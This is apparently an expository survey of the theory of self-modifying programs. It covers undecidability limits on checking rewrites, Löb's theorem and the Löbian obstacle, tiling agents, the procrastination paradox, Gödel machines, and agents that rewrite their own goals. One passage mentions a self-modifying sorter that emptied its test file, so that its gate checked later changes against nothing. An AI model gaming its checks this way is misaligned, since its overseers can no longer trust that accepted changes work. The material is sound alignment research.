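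A check can always tell whether a program will perform a forbidden operation before a deadline only if the check can take longer than the program. Pérez-Acle proves that a much faster check must sometimes be wrong. The proof uses a program that runs the check on the program's own text, then performs the forbidden operation if the check approves and does nothing if it refuses. If the check answers well before the deadline, the program has time to act on the answer and make it wrong. For some programs, an always-correct check therefore needs about as long as it would take to run them until the deadline.

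Pérez-Acle tested eight gates against candidates written to defeat them, with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gate that ran the candidate for the full period was right every time, and one that ran it for half the period was wrong every time.

The same result limits how much the finite memory of real computers helps with checking. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2*ᵐ* different states, so if it has not broken a rule after 2*ᵐ* steps, it never will. Checking is therefore always possible in principle, but running the program for that long could take about 10³⁰ steps with only 100 bits of memory.

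### How accepted changes can make a program worse

A time limit also changes what the gate measures. The bounded score now counts the tasks a program solves within *T* steps, and the true score counts those it solves eventually. Moser and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 how a program's bounded score can rise at every change while its true score falls.

Suppose there are six tasks. The first program, *p*₀, solves them all but waits *T* + 1 steps before each answer. Each change makes one correct answer immediate and replaces another correct answer with a wrong one.

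| Program | Solved in time | Solved late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| *p*₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| *p*₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *p*₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score approves all three changes. A stricter gate, which rejects any change that makes the program fail a task it used to pass, would approve them too, because the lost answers were all late and already counted as failures. None of the programs refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it.

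Moser and colleagues suggest periodically retesting with a longer time limit. Once the program has become *p*₃, it scores 3 under either limit, so the longer test reveals the loss only if someone has kept an earlier version to compare it with. How fast a program can drift when its proposals adapt to the schedule of longer tests is an open question.

If late answers are worthless to the users, the bounded score is the correct measure and *p*₃ is a real improvement. The drift is a failure only because the gate's criterion limited the time for an answer, while the specification allowed as much time as necessary.

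### Predicting whether a property will survive

These gates compare a proposal with the present program. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks instead whether a property that a program has now will survive its next self-modification. A computable rule Φ turns each program *x* into its successor Φ(*x*). Theorem 7 concerns a property *P* of behaviour and makes three assumptions:

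- Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.
- A program that never answers anything lacks *P*, and so does its successor.
- Some program has *P*, but its successor lacks it.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor both have *P* or both lack it. This follows from Rice's theorem, because the answer depends only on the program's behaviour (by the first assumption), is yes for at least one program (by the second), and is no for at least one other (by the third).

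The first assumption is strong for self-modifying programs because two sorters can behave identically but contain different instructions for rewriting themselves. Their successors may then behave differently, and the theorem does not cover such cases.

Corollary 4 is the stronger claim that no algorithm can take a program known to have *P* and decide whether its successor will have it. This doesn't follow, because the theorem also covers programs that lack *P*. Gumbau Mezquita's own example is a counterexample. In it, *P* is the property of answering every input, and each successor answers only the input 0. Every successor therefore lacks *P*, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the present program has *P*.

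The claim does hold for gates, which always halt, if we also assume that some program with *P* has a successor that keeps it. A program can then run the gate on its own text and do the opposite of what the gate predicts. It behaves like a program whose successor loses *P* if the gate predicts that *P* will survive, and like one whose successor keeps *P* if the gate predicts a loss. Either way, the program has *P* and the gate is wrong about the program's successor.

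For example, suppose each successor gives its predecessor's answer plus 1, except that it runs forever on any input where that answer was 7. Again let *P* be the property of answering every input. A program that always answers 7 loses *P* at the next change, while one that always answers 8 keeps it. No gate can predict correctly for every program that has *P*.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that nobody can certify a property permanently until the program's behaviour stops changing. The same rule provides a counterexample. It turns a program that answers 8 to every input into one that answers 9, then 10, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet a simple induction proves that every later version will answer every input. The rule ruins some programs, but none of them appear in this sequence. Gumbau Mezquita allows that Theorem 7 may no longer apply if Φ can use only a small, fixed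 set of transformations.

### What a gate can check

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that no computable procedure can soundly and completely certify that a system has artificial general intelligence. It infers that self-improvement schemes that rely on the system certifying itself in this way are "ill-posed". This would follow if the system had to judge every possible program correctly. But a self-modifying program has to judge only the changes it considers, and it can reject any it cannot check. It can also keep to a restricted class of programs for which checking always works. Rice's theorem allows many such classes because it applies only to algorithms that must judge every program.

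Sorting networks are one such class. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps that each compare the numbers in two given positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. According to a standard theorem, a network for ten numbers sorts every list of ten if it sorts all 1,024 lists made up of zeros and ones. If a sorter changed only its network for ten numbers, a gate could therefore run those 1,024 tests and always determine correctly whether the new network sorts. This finite test can cover infinitely many lists because the form of the program limits how it can go wrong.

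Pérez-Acle describes the general aim as a checkable set of programs that contains everything the gate must approve and nothing it must refuse. It doesn't matter which of the remaining harmless programs the set includes. For example, the verifier for eBPF, which lets users add small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs that it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones.

Simulations suggest that ordinary programs are seldom hard to judge. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions on a simple machine. In 98.2 per cent of cases, sound methods settled whether the program would ever perform the forbidden operation, and they were never wrong. The same methods did worse at determining whether a program's published output depended on a secret, settling only 42.6 per cent of the cases with a known answer.

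A second experiment tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps caught all of them. Random programs are a favourable sample, however, because a program that searches for changes its gate will approve may be much more likely to find unsafe changes that the gate misses.

Rejecting a good program may also do no harm, because another program with the same behaviour may be easy to check. If a fixed program never performs the forbidden operation, replacing every instruction for that operation with one that halts leaves its behaviour unchanged. The new program clearly follows the rule because it contains no forbidden instruction. A check that rejects every program containing such an instruction therefore rejects many safe programs, but for each of them it accepts another program that behaves the same way.

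The same method doesn't work for the requirement to answer every input. Given any sound theory, a program can list all the programs that the theory proves will always answer with a number. Another program can then take an input *n*, run the *n*th program on the list with input *n*, and add 1 to the result. This program always answers, but it differs from the *n*th program on the list at input *n*, for every *n*. A gate that relies on that theory therefore can never approve any program that behaves this way.

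## Löb's theorem and the problem of approving a successor

A gate that accepts only proved improvements makes no mistakes if its theory is sound. Programmers may be confident that the theory is sound, but the program may also need to prove it, because if its successor has the same kind of gate, the successor's later changes will be only as good as the proofs that gate accepts. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness, because it proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ.

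### The proof of Löb's theorem

For Peano arithmetic (PA), Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. The proof uses three properties of □, here called checking (if PA proves φ, it proves □φ), chaining (PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)) and repetition (PA proves □φ → □□φ). It also uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then φ", meaning that PA proves L ↔ (□L → φ). L comes from Gödel's diagonal lemma, which does for formulas what Kleene's recursion theorem does for programs. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that this same sentence has the property.

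Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves each of the following lines:

1. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the equivalence above.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). Line 1 has a proof, so by checking, PA proves that it has one.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). By chaining, a proof of L would combine with the proof of line 1 to give a proof of □L → φ.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). Chaining again splits the right-hand side of line 3.
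5. □L → □□L. This is repetition.
6. □L → □φ. Line 5 supplies the □□L that line 4 asks for, so if L is provable, φ is provable too.
7. □L → φ. This combines line 6 with the assumption □φ → φ.
8. L. Line 7 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
9. □L. Line 8 has a proof, so by checking, PA proves that it has one.
10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

Only line 7 uses the assumption. The argument works for any theory that meets the three conditions, including ZFC. For example, if ZFC proves "if ZFC proves that this program sorts every list, then the program does", then ZFC already proves that the program sorts every list.

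Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Since □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to the consistency of PA, PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, meaning that PA does not prove φ. If PA does not prove φ, then adding ¬φ to it causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which can happen only if PA proves φ.

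### A parent that acts only on proof

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies the theorem to programs that build other programs. The paper is an early draft, released for comment before review. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff refined the work at two MIRI workshops. They call agents "tiling" if their decision systems approve building highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats.

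In the simplest case, an agent has a goal G and a theory T, and performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves G. Suppose that one such agent, the parent, is considering whether to build another, the offspring, which will follow the same rule with the same G and T. The parent needs a proof that building the offspring achieves G. If the offspring is sure to act, the natural argument goes like this:

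1. The offspring will perform an action *b* only if it has found a proof in T that *b* achieves G.
2. So for whatever action *b* the offspring performs, T proves that *b* achieves G.
3. Whatever T proves is true, so *b* does achieve G.
4. So building the offspring achieves G.

The parent can establish step 1 by examining the code it is about to write, and step 2 follows from it. Step 3 requires the soundness schema. For every action *b* that the offspring might choose, the parent has to prove that if T proves "*b* achieves G", then *b* achieves G. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular *b* only if it already proves that *b* achieves G. Because of this limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, the parent would have to check all these actions in advance, which is the work it was building the offspring to do.

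The programmers trust proofs in T, or they would have given the program a different theory, and they infer from this that the first agent's actions will be good. People readily accept this argument, but the agent cannot apply it to its own offspring, as the mathematician Benja Fallenstein points out in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013).

Despite this obstacle, a program can prove that particular code is correct. For example, a sorter can prove in PA that merge sort works and switch to it. The problem arises when the specification also covers later changes. Suppose the gate requires a proof that the new version will sort every list and will only ever switch to versions that do the same. A proposal then replaces the sorter's method of searching for proofs with a faster one and leaves everything else unchanged, including the gate. The sorter cannot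 approve this change by the argument above, because what the new version does later will depend on proofs that nobody has found yet.

### The suggester-verifier model

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares find the same gap in a more detailed model that allows for uncertainty about the environment. Their agent has an intelligent but untrusted suggester and a simple verifier. It also has a fallback policy *f*, which gives a default action *f*(*o*), such as doing nothing, for each observation *o*.

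When the agent observes *o*, the suggester may propose an action *a* together with a formal proof in T. Let *U*(*o*, *a*) be the expected utility of taking action *a* after observing *o*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof has to establish what Fallenstein and Soares call a target theorem:

*U*(*o*, *a*) ≥ *U*(*o*, *f*(*o*)).

If the proof is valid, the agent performs *a*; otherwise, it performs *f*(*o*). If T is sound, the agent does at least as well in expectation as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is.

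Now suppose that action *a* installs a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, utility function *U*′, fallback policy *f*′ and theory T′. Let *s*′(*o*′) be the action that the successor actually takes after its next observation *o*′, and let *P*′(*o*′) be the probability of that observation. The model also allows a probability *P*′(∗) that the successor stops working as an agent that receives observations and acts on them, in which case the utility is *U*∗. The parent can derive its target theorem from three statements:

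- *U*(*o*, *a*) = *P*′(∗)·*U*∗ + Σ *P*′(*o*′)·*U*′(*o*′, *s*′(*o*′)). The value of installing the successor is the average value of what happens next.
- *P*′(∗)·*U*∗ + Σ *P*′(*o*′)·*U*′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)) ≥ *U*(*o*, *f*(*o*)). If the successor always used its own fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the parent's fallback action.
- *U*′(*o*′, *s*′(*o*′)) ≥ *U*′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)) for every *o*′. The successor's actual choice is never worse than its fallback.

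For example, suppose the parent's fallback action is worth 0.4, there are two equally likely next observations, and nothing can break. If the successor's fallback is worth 0.3 after one observation and 0.5 after the other, its average is also 0.4. If the third statement is true, the successor does at least this well after each observation, so installing it is worth at least 0.4.

The first two statements are about the environment and the fallback policies, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves them. The third depends on the successor's reasoning. By inspecting the successor's code, the parent can prove that for every *o*′, either the successor uses its fallback action, or T′ proves that its chosen action is at least as good as the fallback. If the successor uses its fallback action, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Otherwise, the parent has to infer the inequality from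 the fact that T′ proves it, which requires T to prove the soundness schema for T′ in a form that covers all observations and actions at once.

With the schema, the whole argument works, but T and T′ cannot be the same theory unless that theory is inconsistent. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write down a theory that extends ZFC and includes its own soundness schema among its axioms. This theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, it would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, so a verifier that used it could approve any action.

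If T and T′ are both ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, the parent lacks the schema and cannot justify the change. It also cannot justify leaving its code as it is, because in this model the unchanged agent is another successor.

### A ladder of theories

A theory that cannot prove its own soundness can still prove the soundness of a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe a simple way to use this, from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the schema for T₁, and so on. All these theories are consistent if we assume, in addition to ZFC, that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

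An agent that reasons in T₇ can now approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because the axioms of T₇ include the soundness schema for T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the program uses T₀ and has no lower theory to pass on, so it cannot justify an eighth rewrite in this way.

Every rewrite, however small the change, leaves the successor with a theory one level weaker than its predecessor's. T₇, unlike T₆, proves that T₆ is consistent, so the first successor's gate will refuse some correct changes that its parent's gate would have accepted. The program cannot return to a stronger theory either. T₇ contains T₆, so a proof in T₆ that T₇ is sound would also show that T₆ is sound, which Löb's theorem rules out.

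Fallenstein and Soares find the ladder unsatisfactory, but its finite length is less of a practical limit than it may seem. One short program can list the axioms of Tₙ for any *n*, so a higher starting level requires little more than a longer number. A number with a thousand digits allows more rewrites than any physical computer could carry out. The ladder still requires the authors to fix a limit on the number of rewrites in advance, and it offers no reason why a program should trust its successor less than itself when the two reason equally well. (Some infinite sequences of theories have no last step, but they have costs of their own.)

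### The procrastination paradox

A looser standard, under which an agent can simply trust a successor like itself, can go wrong. Fallenstein and Soares give an example in which an agent's goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

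The agent considers waiting. At the next step, it will either press the button or have proved that the button will still get pressed if it waits again. If it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button.

In the suggester-verifier model, pressing the button has utility 1 and is the fallback action. The utility of waiting is the utility of whatever the agent does next. If T includes its own soundness schema, T proves that the next action has a utility of at least 1, because that action is either the fallback or one that T proves to be at least as good. So T proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and the verifier approves it. Each proof relies on the next proof's conclusion being true, and the agent never presses the button.

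An agent that uses ZFC has no such proof, so it presses the button instead. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses the ladder also presses the button eventually, but only when it runs out of levels. Starting from T₇, it could justify waiting seven times, since each theory implies that the proofs in the one below are sound, and the agent with T₀ would then have to press. A ladder with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ levels would permit 10¹⁰⁰⁰ delays, and nobody would live long enough to see the button pressed. Each proof would still be correct, because the goal sets no deadline.

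The paradox is a test for any proposed way around the obstacle, because the trust that lets a program approve a harmless rewrite may also let it put off a task forever. According to Fallenstein and Soares, versions of the paradox caused trouble for two attempts to avoid the obstacle. One used probabilities instead of proofs, so the problem is not limited to formal logic.

### Four kinds of trust

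In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver describes four kinds of trust that a reasoning machine ought to be capable of, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft. His machine may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A in its theory T. In each of the four cases, the machine seems to have good grounds for acting but cannot.

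Naturalistic trust is trust in another reasoner. If the machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can conclude □A but not A. To infer A, it has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it has already concluded that the proof will pass.

Reflective trust is a machine's trust in its own future proofs. A machine that reasons in a theory T may have a short proof that T proves A, while the proof of A itself is far too long to compute, so the machine can never complete the proof it needs in order to act.

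Weaver points out that the programmers can solve both problems by changing the rules to let the machine act on □A as well as on A. The machine still cannot derive A, but it no longer has to do so before acting.

The same change does not help with disjunctive trust, where the machine has proved "A or □A". Weaver credits this form of the problem to Cameron Freer. Either alternative would permit the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either separately. For example, if A is the statement that PA is consistent, PA proves "A or □A", because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including A. If PA is sound, it proves neither A nor □A.

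A parent in the suggester-verifier model can prove that its successor will either use the fallback action, in which case the required inequality holds, or have a proof of the inequality. This statement has the form "A or □A".

Weaver rejects the idea of handling such cases by deleting every □ from a sentence before deciding whether it permits the action, because this can turn true sentences into false ones. For example, PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Without the two provability predicates, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to the false claim that PA is inconsistent.

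The remaining kind is reflectively coherent trust, or reflectively coherent quantified belief. The action now requires a general statement, ∀*n* A(*n*), which says that every number *n* has property A. The machine has proved ∀*n* □A(*n*), which says that T proves A for each number separately. Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether there is a theory T that proves ∀*n* A(*n*) whenever it proves ∀*n* □A(*n*).

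Weaver proves that no consistent theory that contains PA, and whose axioms a program can list, has this property. Let A(*n*) be the statement "*n* is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". The argument, which T itself can carry out, has two cases for any given *n*:

- If *n* is not the code of such a proof, a finite mechanical check confirms this, and T can reproduce the check as a proof. So T proves A(*n*).
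- If *n* is the code of such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves every sentence. So T proves A(*n*) in this case too.

Therefore T proves ∀*n* □A(*n*). If T were reflectively coherent, it would also prove ∀*n* A(*n*), which means that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. T would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

Weaver's proof is compatible with the Yudkowsky and Herreshoff draft, whose abstract reports technical methods that avoid the Löbian obstacle. His proof concerns a theory that draws conclusions about its own proofs, whereas an agent can use one theory and give its successor another. On the ladder, if T₇ proves that T₆ proves A(*n*) for every *n*, then T₇ proves ∀*n* A(*n*), since it has the soundness schema for T₆. In particular, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, which no theorem rules out. According to the draft's abstract,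 the methods only partly address the "underlying puzzles of rational coherence". Weaver's result means that nobody can fully solve the puzzle of reflectively coherent belief for theories of the kind he considers. He proposes that the machine act on what he calls assertibility, a notion distinct from provability.

### Whether real programs meet the obstacle

Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student working on program verification, doubted that any of this would matter in practice. In comments on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013), a post by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, he noted that people predict their own behaviour well enough without running into Löb's theorem. He added that engineers routinely prove facts about programs, although the general problem is undecidable.

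He gave an example of a program that repeatedly calls one routine to choose its actions and evaluates a possible replacement. The program has to determine whether, from some point on, its utility will always be higher with the new routine. There may be no algorithm that can answer this for every possible routine, but the program can choose a routine that is easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every transition between groups that might occur, perhaps along with some that cannot. The result is a finite automaton, and an algorithm can decide such questions about any finite automaton.

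Fallenstein replied that the obstacle is unrelated to undecidability. MIRI's work starts from a rule that every change must come with a proof of its safety, and the difficulty arises only when that proof has to refer to what the successor will prove. The halting problem does not make program analysis impossible, and MIRI's argument does not assume that it does.

According to Fallenstein, a self-improving program would need proofs of this sort. Suppose a program builds a successor, which builds another, and so on up to the millionth. The first program cannot analyse in detail the millionth, whose design will depend on ideas that only much more capable programs will have. It can only argue that each program builds safe successors because its own builder builds only safe successors. Steinhardt replied that he was not convinced he would reason this way, and that the arguments began to look doubtful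 when he tried to think of concrete cases.

Steinhardt's method avoids the obstacle for any successor that the program can analyse directly. It would have trouble with a successor that will choose its own later changes by searching for proofs, because the program cannot foresee those changes. If the program ignores what the proofs mean, it cannot rule out any change, including bad ones. If it assumes that proved changes are good, it uses the soundness schema. The objection therefore succeeds only for a program that keeps to successors it can analyse.

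In the same discussion of *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Paul Christiano, who had worked on the problem at MIRI's workshops, made a more modest case for studying it. He agreed that people reason successfully about their own future behaviour. But no formal framework yet captured the idea that one's decisions are good because one's beliefs correspond to reality, and he thought this was worth understanding whether or not proofs turned out to be the right tool.

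The case for using proofs depends on how many changes a program will make. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein considers a billion rewrites. If each has an independent one in 100 billion chance of corrupting the program's goals, the chance that all of them succeed is about 99 per cent. If the risk per rewrite is one in a billion, that chance falls to about 37 per cent. Proofs in a sound theory do not accumulate risk in this way, because if the axioms are true, every theorem is true.

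Steinhardt had suggested using martingales, a tool from probability theory, to bound the total risk over a long series of changes even when individual steps are uncertain. Fallenstein accepted that this allows somewhat greater risks at certain steps, but thought that most steps would still require extreme confidence. Tests could not provide that confidence, because an early rewrite might show its worst effects only once the program had become far more powerful. Fallenstein expected a practical system to prove facts about how its code runs on ideal hardware and to use probability for the rest, including whether its actions would have good results in the physical world.

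Neither Fallenstein nor Steinhardt had a working example. Fallenstein predicted that even a human mind running on a computer would fail if it tried to modify itself billions of times by ordinary reasoning, or would stop because it could not be confident enough. Steinhardt thought that some more human-like form of reasoning would probably be safe enough and would not be subject to Löb's theorem. Fallenstein could imagine that but thought it unlikely.

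One reader of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft objected that its agent was only one of perhaps ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on it was unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky replied that a formal model, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it fails to do. When he announced the draft, he compared the work to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a practical chess program, but someone who couldn't give it would not yet understand the problem.

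Another reader suggested keeping the top level of the program fixed. An AI could have unchanging thinking and decision algorithms and a database of beliefs that can change. Its ultimate goal would be part of the decision algorithm, so the program could not rewrite it. But the reader acknowledged that the goal makes sense only in terms of certain beliefs, which can change.

A program can stay correct without proving the soundness schema if one level of it never changes. Suppose the sorter's gate accepts a new version only with a proof in PA that it sorts every list and leaves the gate's code alone. If PA is sound, every later version will sort correctly. The programmers can show this by induction on the number of changes, relying on their own trust in PA instead of the schema, so the program never has to prove it. However, the program can never replace the gate, even with a better one.

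A commenter on the Yudkowsky and Herreshoff draft argued that even a fixed algorithm leaves part of the problem unsolved. An AI that never rewrites its code still changes its beliefs as evidence comes in, and it has to decide whether more evidence is worth gathering. Its designers could build in a rule that information is good, but the commenter wanted an agent that looks for information because it expects to make better decisions with it. Such an agent needs some grounds for trusting its own later reasoning.

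## Rewrites judged by the program's present goal

When the sorter emptied its test file, its gate checked the change against the empty file. An obvious remedy is to judge every change, including a change to the criterion, by the criterion in place before that change.

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a self-rewriting program called a Gödel machine. It may replace any part of its own software, but only after proving that the replacement will serve its present goal better than carrying on unchanged.

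### How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine runs two programs side by side. A solver deals with the environment, and can be any ordinary learning program. A searcher looks for proofs about the machine itself. The goal is a utility function *u*, usually the total reward that the machine can expect from now until its last step *T*:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*].

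Here *s* is everything in the machine's memory, *Env* is the state of the environment, and *r* is the reward at each step. The designers can choose another formula, such as the worst-case reward.

The machine's memory also holds a list of axioms, which cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next
- rewards and costs, for example that a certain input adds 3 to the total reward
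- whatever the designers know about how the environment responds
- the initial contents of memory, including the initial program
- the utility function
- ordinary mathematics, including arithmetic and probability

The searcher runs programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those with a higher initial probability, usually the shorter ones. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in its first round, two in the next, then four. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of part of memory. Every line is therefore correct if the axioms are true.

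A proof-writing program also proposes a replacement program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a target theorem, a statement about some time *t*₁ in the near future:

*u*(state at *t*₁ with the switch on) > *u*(state at *t*₁ with the switch off).

The switch is a single bit of memory. If it is on, *switchprog* takes over at *t*₁ and may overwrite everything except the parts the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the current input. If it is off, the present program and its search continue. When the machine finds a target theorem, it checks that there is still time before *t*₁, turns the switch on, waits, and hands over control.

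### What the optimality theorem guarantees

The value of leaving the switch off includes any better rewrite that the present program would find later. Suppose *switchprog* is worth 50, but the unchanged machine would soon find a rewrite that makes waiting worth 80. The target theorem would then be false, even if *switchprog* is far better than the current solver. Schmidhuber concludes in Theorem 4.1 that any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", because starting it now is worth more than waiting for an alternative.

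"Optimal" here means only that the rewrite beats whatever the present searcher would go on to produce, as measured by *u* and predicted by the axioms. A program that scores 1,000 on *u* doesn't affect the comparison if the searcher would never find it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself, since requiring proof means missing many improvements.

Theorem 4.1 assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak if "worth more" refers to the real world. Consistent axioms could still falsely imply that pressing a certain lever brings a large reward. The machine might then prove that it should replace its solver with a program that presses the lever forever, and earn nothing. The guarantee holds only if what the axioms imply about rewards is true.

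Schmidhuber's machine can rewrite any part of its software if it first proves the target theorem for that change. It might replace or supplement its axioms with theorems derived from them, which would shorten later proofs. It might speed up its proof searcher, or delete it if the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever. It can also change its utility function, but not to a "bogus" one that gives huge rewards for nothing, because the change must be useful according to the present function.

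Schmidhuber also considers what would prevent a later rewrite from being destructive once the first has replaced the searcher. He answers that the proof justifying the first rewrite must already take into account every later rewrite that the first makes possible. Any correct proof the machine finds will do this, but the requirement makes such proofs harder to find, because to evaluate a successor that will rewrite itself, the machine has to prove something about the rewrites that successor will accept.

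### Two objections from Löb's theorem

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines run into the Löbian obstacle. In terms of their suggester-verifier design, a Gödel machine is an agent whose fallback is to continue as the same Gödel machine.

A Gödel machine may consider a rewrite that installs another Gödel machine with the same theory. The present machine cannot prove that this theory is even consistent, so it cannot prove that the rewrites its successor accepts will serve its present goal.

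The objection applies to one of Schmidhuber's own examples. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small overhead of the change. But reaching the next rewrite sooner helps only if that rewrite is good, and the machine's proof can't rely on that, just as the sorter's couldn't in the case of a faster proof search.

Fallenstein and Soares also object that the machine cannot prove its own axioms consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that, if it keeps its current program, it will one day derive a target theorem from a contradiction. An inconsistent machine could accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. Keeping the current program would then be worth at least as much as any proposal. They conclude that the machine can never prove that an action is strictly better than keeping its current program. Schmidhuber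 also describes a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, but this helps little, because keeping the current program could, by luck, be worth more than the proposal.

The conclusion is too general, because the machine can sometimes prove an upper limit on what the fallback could earn, even with luck. Schmidhuber describes a solver that earns nothing during a long initial set-up phase, in an environment where the best policy is to keep pressing a lever. Suppose 100 steps remain, each press earns 1, no action earns more, and switching to a lever-pressing program takes 2 steps. That program will earn 98. If the unchanged machine needs at least 5 steps before any other program can take over, it will earn at most 95, whatever it later accepts. The machine can prove that 98 is greater than 95 without proving that its axioms are consistent. The other objection doesn't apply either, since the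 lever-pressing program never searches for proofs.

A Gödel machine can therefore make some rewrites, such as switching to a program simple enough to analyse completely. The objections are serious for open-ended self-improvement, where both sides of the comparison depend on proofs that nobody has found yet. They do not refute Theorem 4.1, because it describes only what follows if the machine finds a proof.

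In a 2006 version of the paper, well before these objections, Schmidhuber answered a more general question about undecidability. He wrote that the machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove useful, and that people can do no better. That answer doesn't fit the Löbian obstacle well, because programmers who trust the axioms can use that trust to justify the faster searcher, while the machine cannot.

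At least one member of his group saw a possible problem. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, who was building a Gödel machine. Steunebrink's system could already interrupt and inspect its own running code about 50 million times a second. He was working on how to describe the system's behaviour inside a program that the system itself runs, and he listed the implications of Löb's theorem among the "possible theoretical hurdles". The interview predates Fallenstein and Soares's paper, so it was not a reply to it. Steunebrink was also working on a different kind of system, and expected people to have to test and correct a growing AI much as they do children at school.

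### An equivalence that leaves the objections standing

Zhang and colleagues extend Schmidhuber's guarantee to their introspective programs, which simulate themselves for at most *T* steps before each change (this *T* is not the machine's lifetime). The evaluator accepts a rewrite only if the simulated run contains a valid proof of a target theorem, with *t*₁ still ahead. The modifier is a proof searcher like Schmidhuber's. They show in Theorem A4 that these programs are equivalent to Gödel machines, in the sense that both start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and respond identically to the environment in between. They conclude in Theorem A5 that the introspective programs' rewrites are globally optimal too.

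This does not answer either objection. If two machines always make the same rewrites, neither can make a rewrite that one of them cannot justify. Theorem A5 also repeats the assumption that the axioms are consistent, and its proof relies on the claim that if they are, any proved comparison of utilities is true. The worthless lever example shows that this claim is false.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the Löbian obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor, but say their construction needs only approximate trust over the *T* simulated steps. They add that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality" and can only approach it as *T* grows. Under Theorem A5, however, every rewrite is globally optimal, whatever the value of *T*. The two claims are compatible only if they concern different programs or different kinds of optimality, and they don't explain which.

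### Three ways to value a future with a different goal

A program that evaluates a change of goal has to settle which goal to use and whether to predict how the change will affect its behaviour. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study these choices without requiring proofs. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and, in one version of the model, the utility function that it will have at the next step. Its estimates of expected utility already take account of everything it believes. It multiplies utility one step later by a discount factor γ, two steps later by γ², and so on. They compare three kinds of agent:

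- A hedonistic agent evaluates each future situation with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts how the changed version will actually behave.

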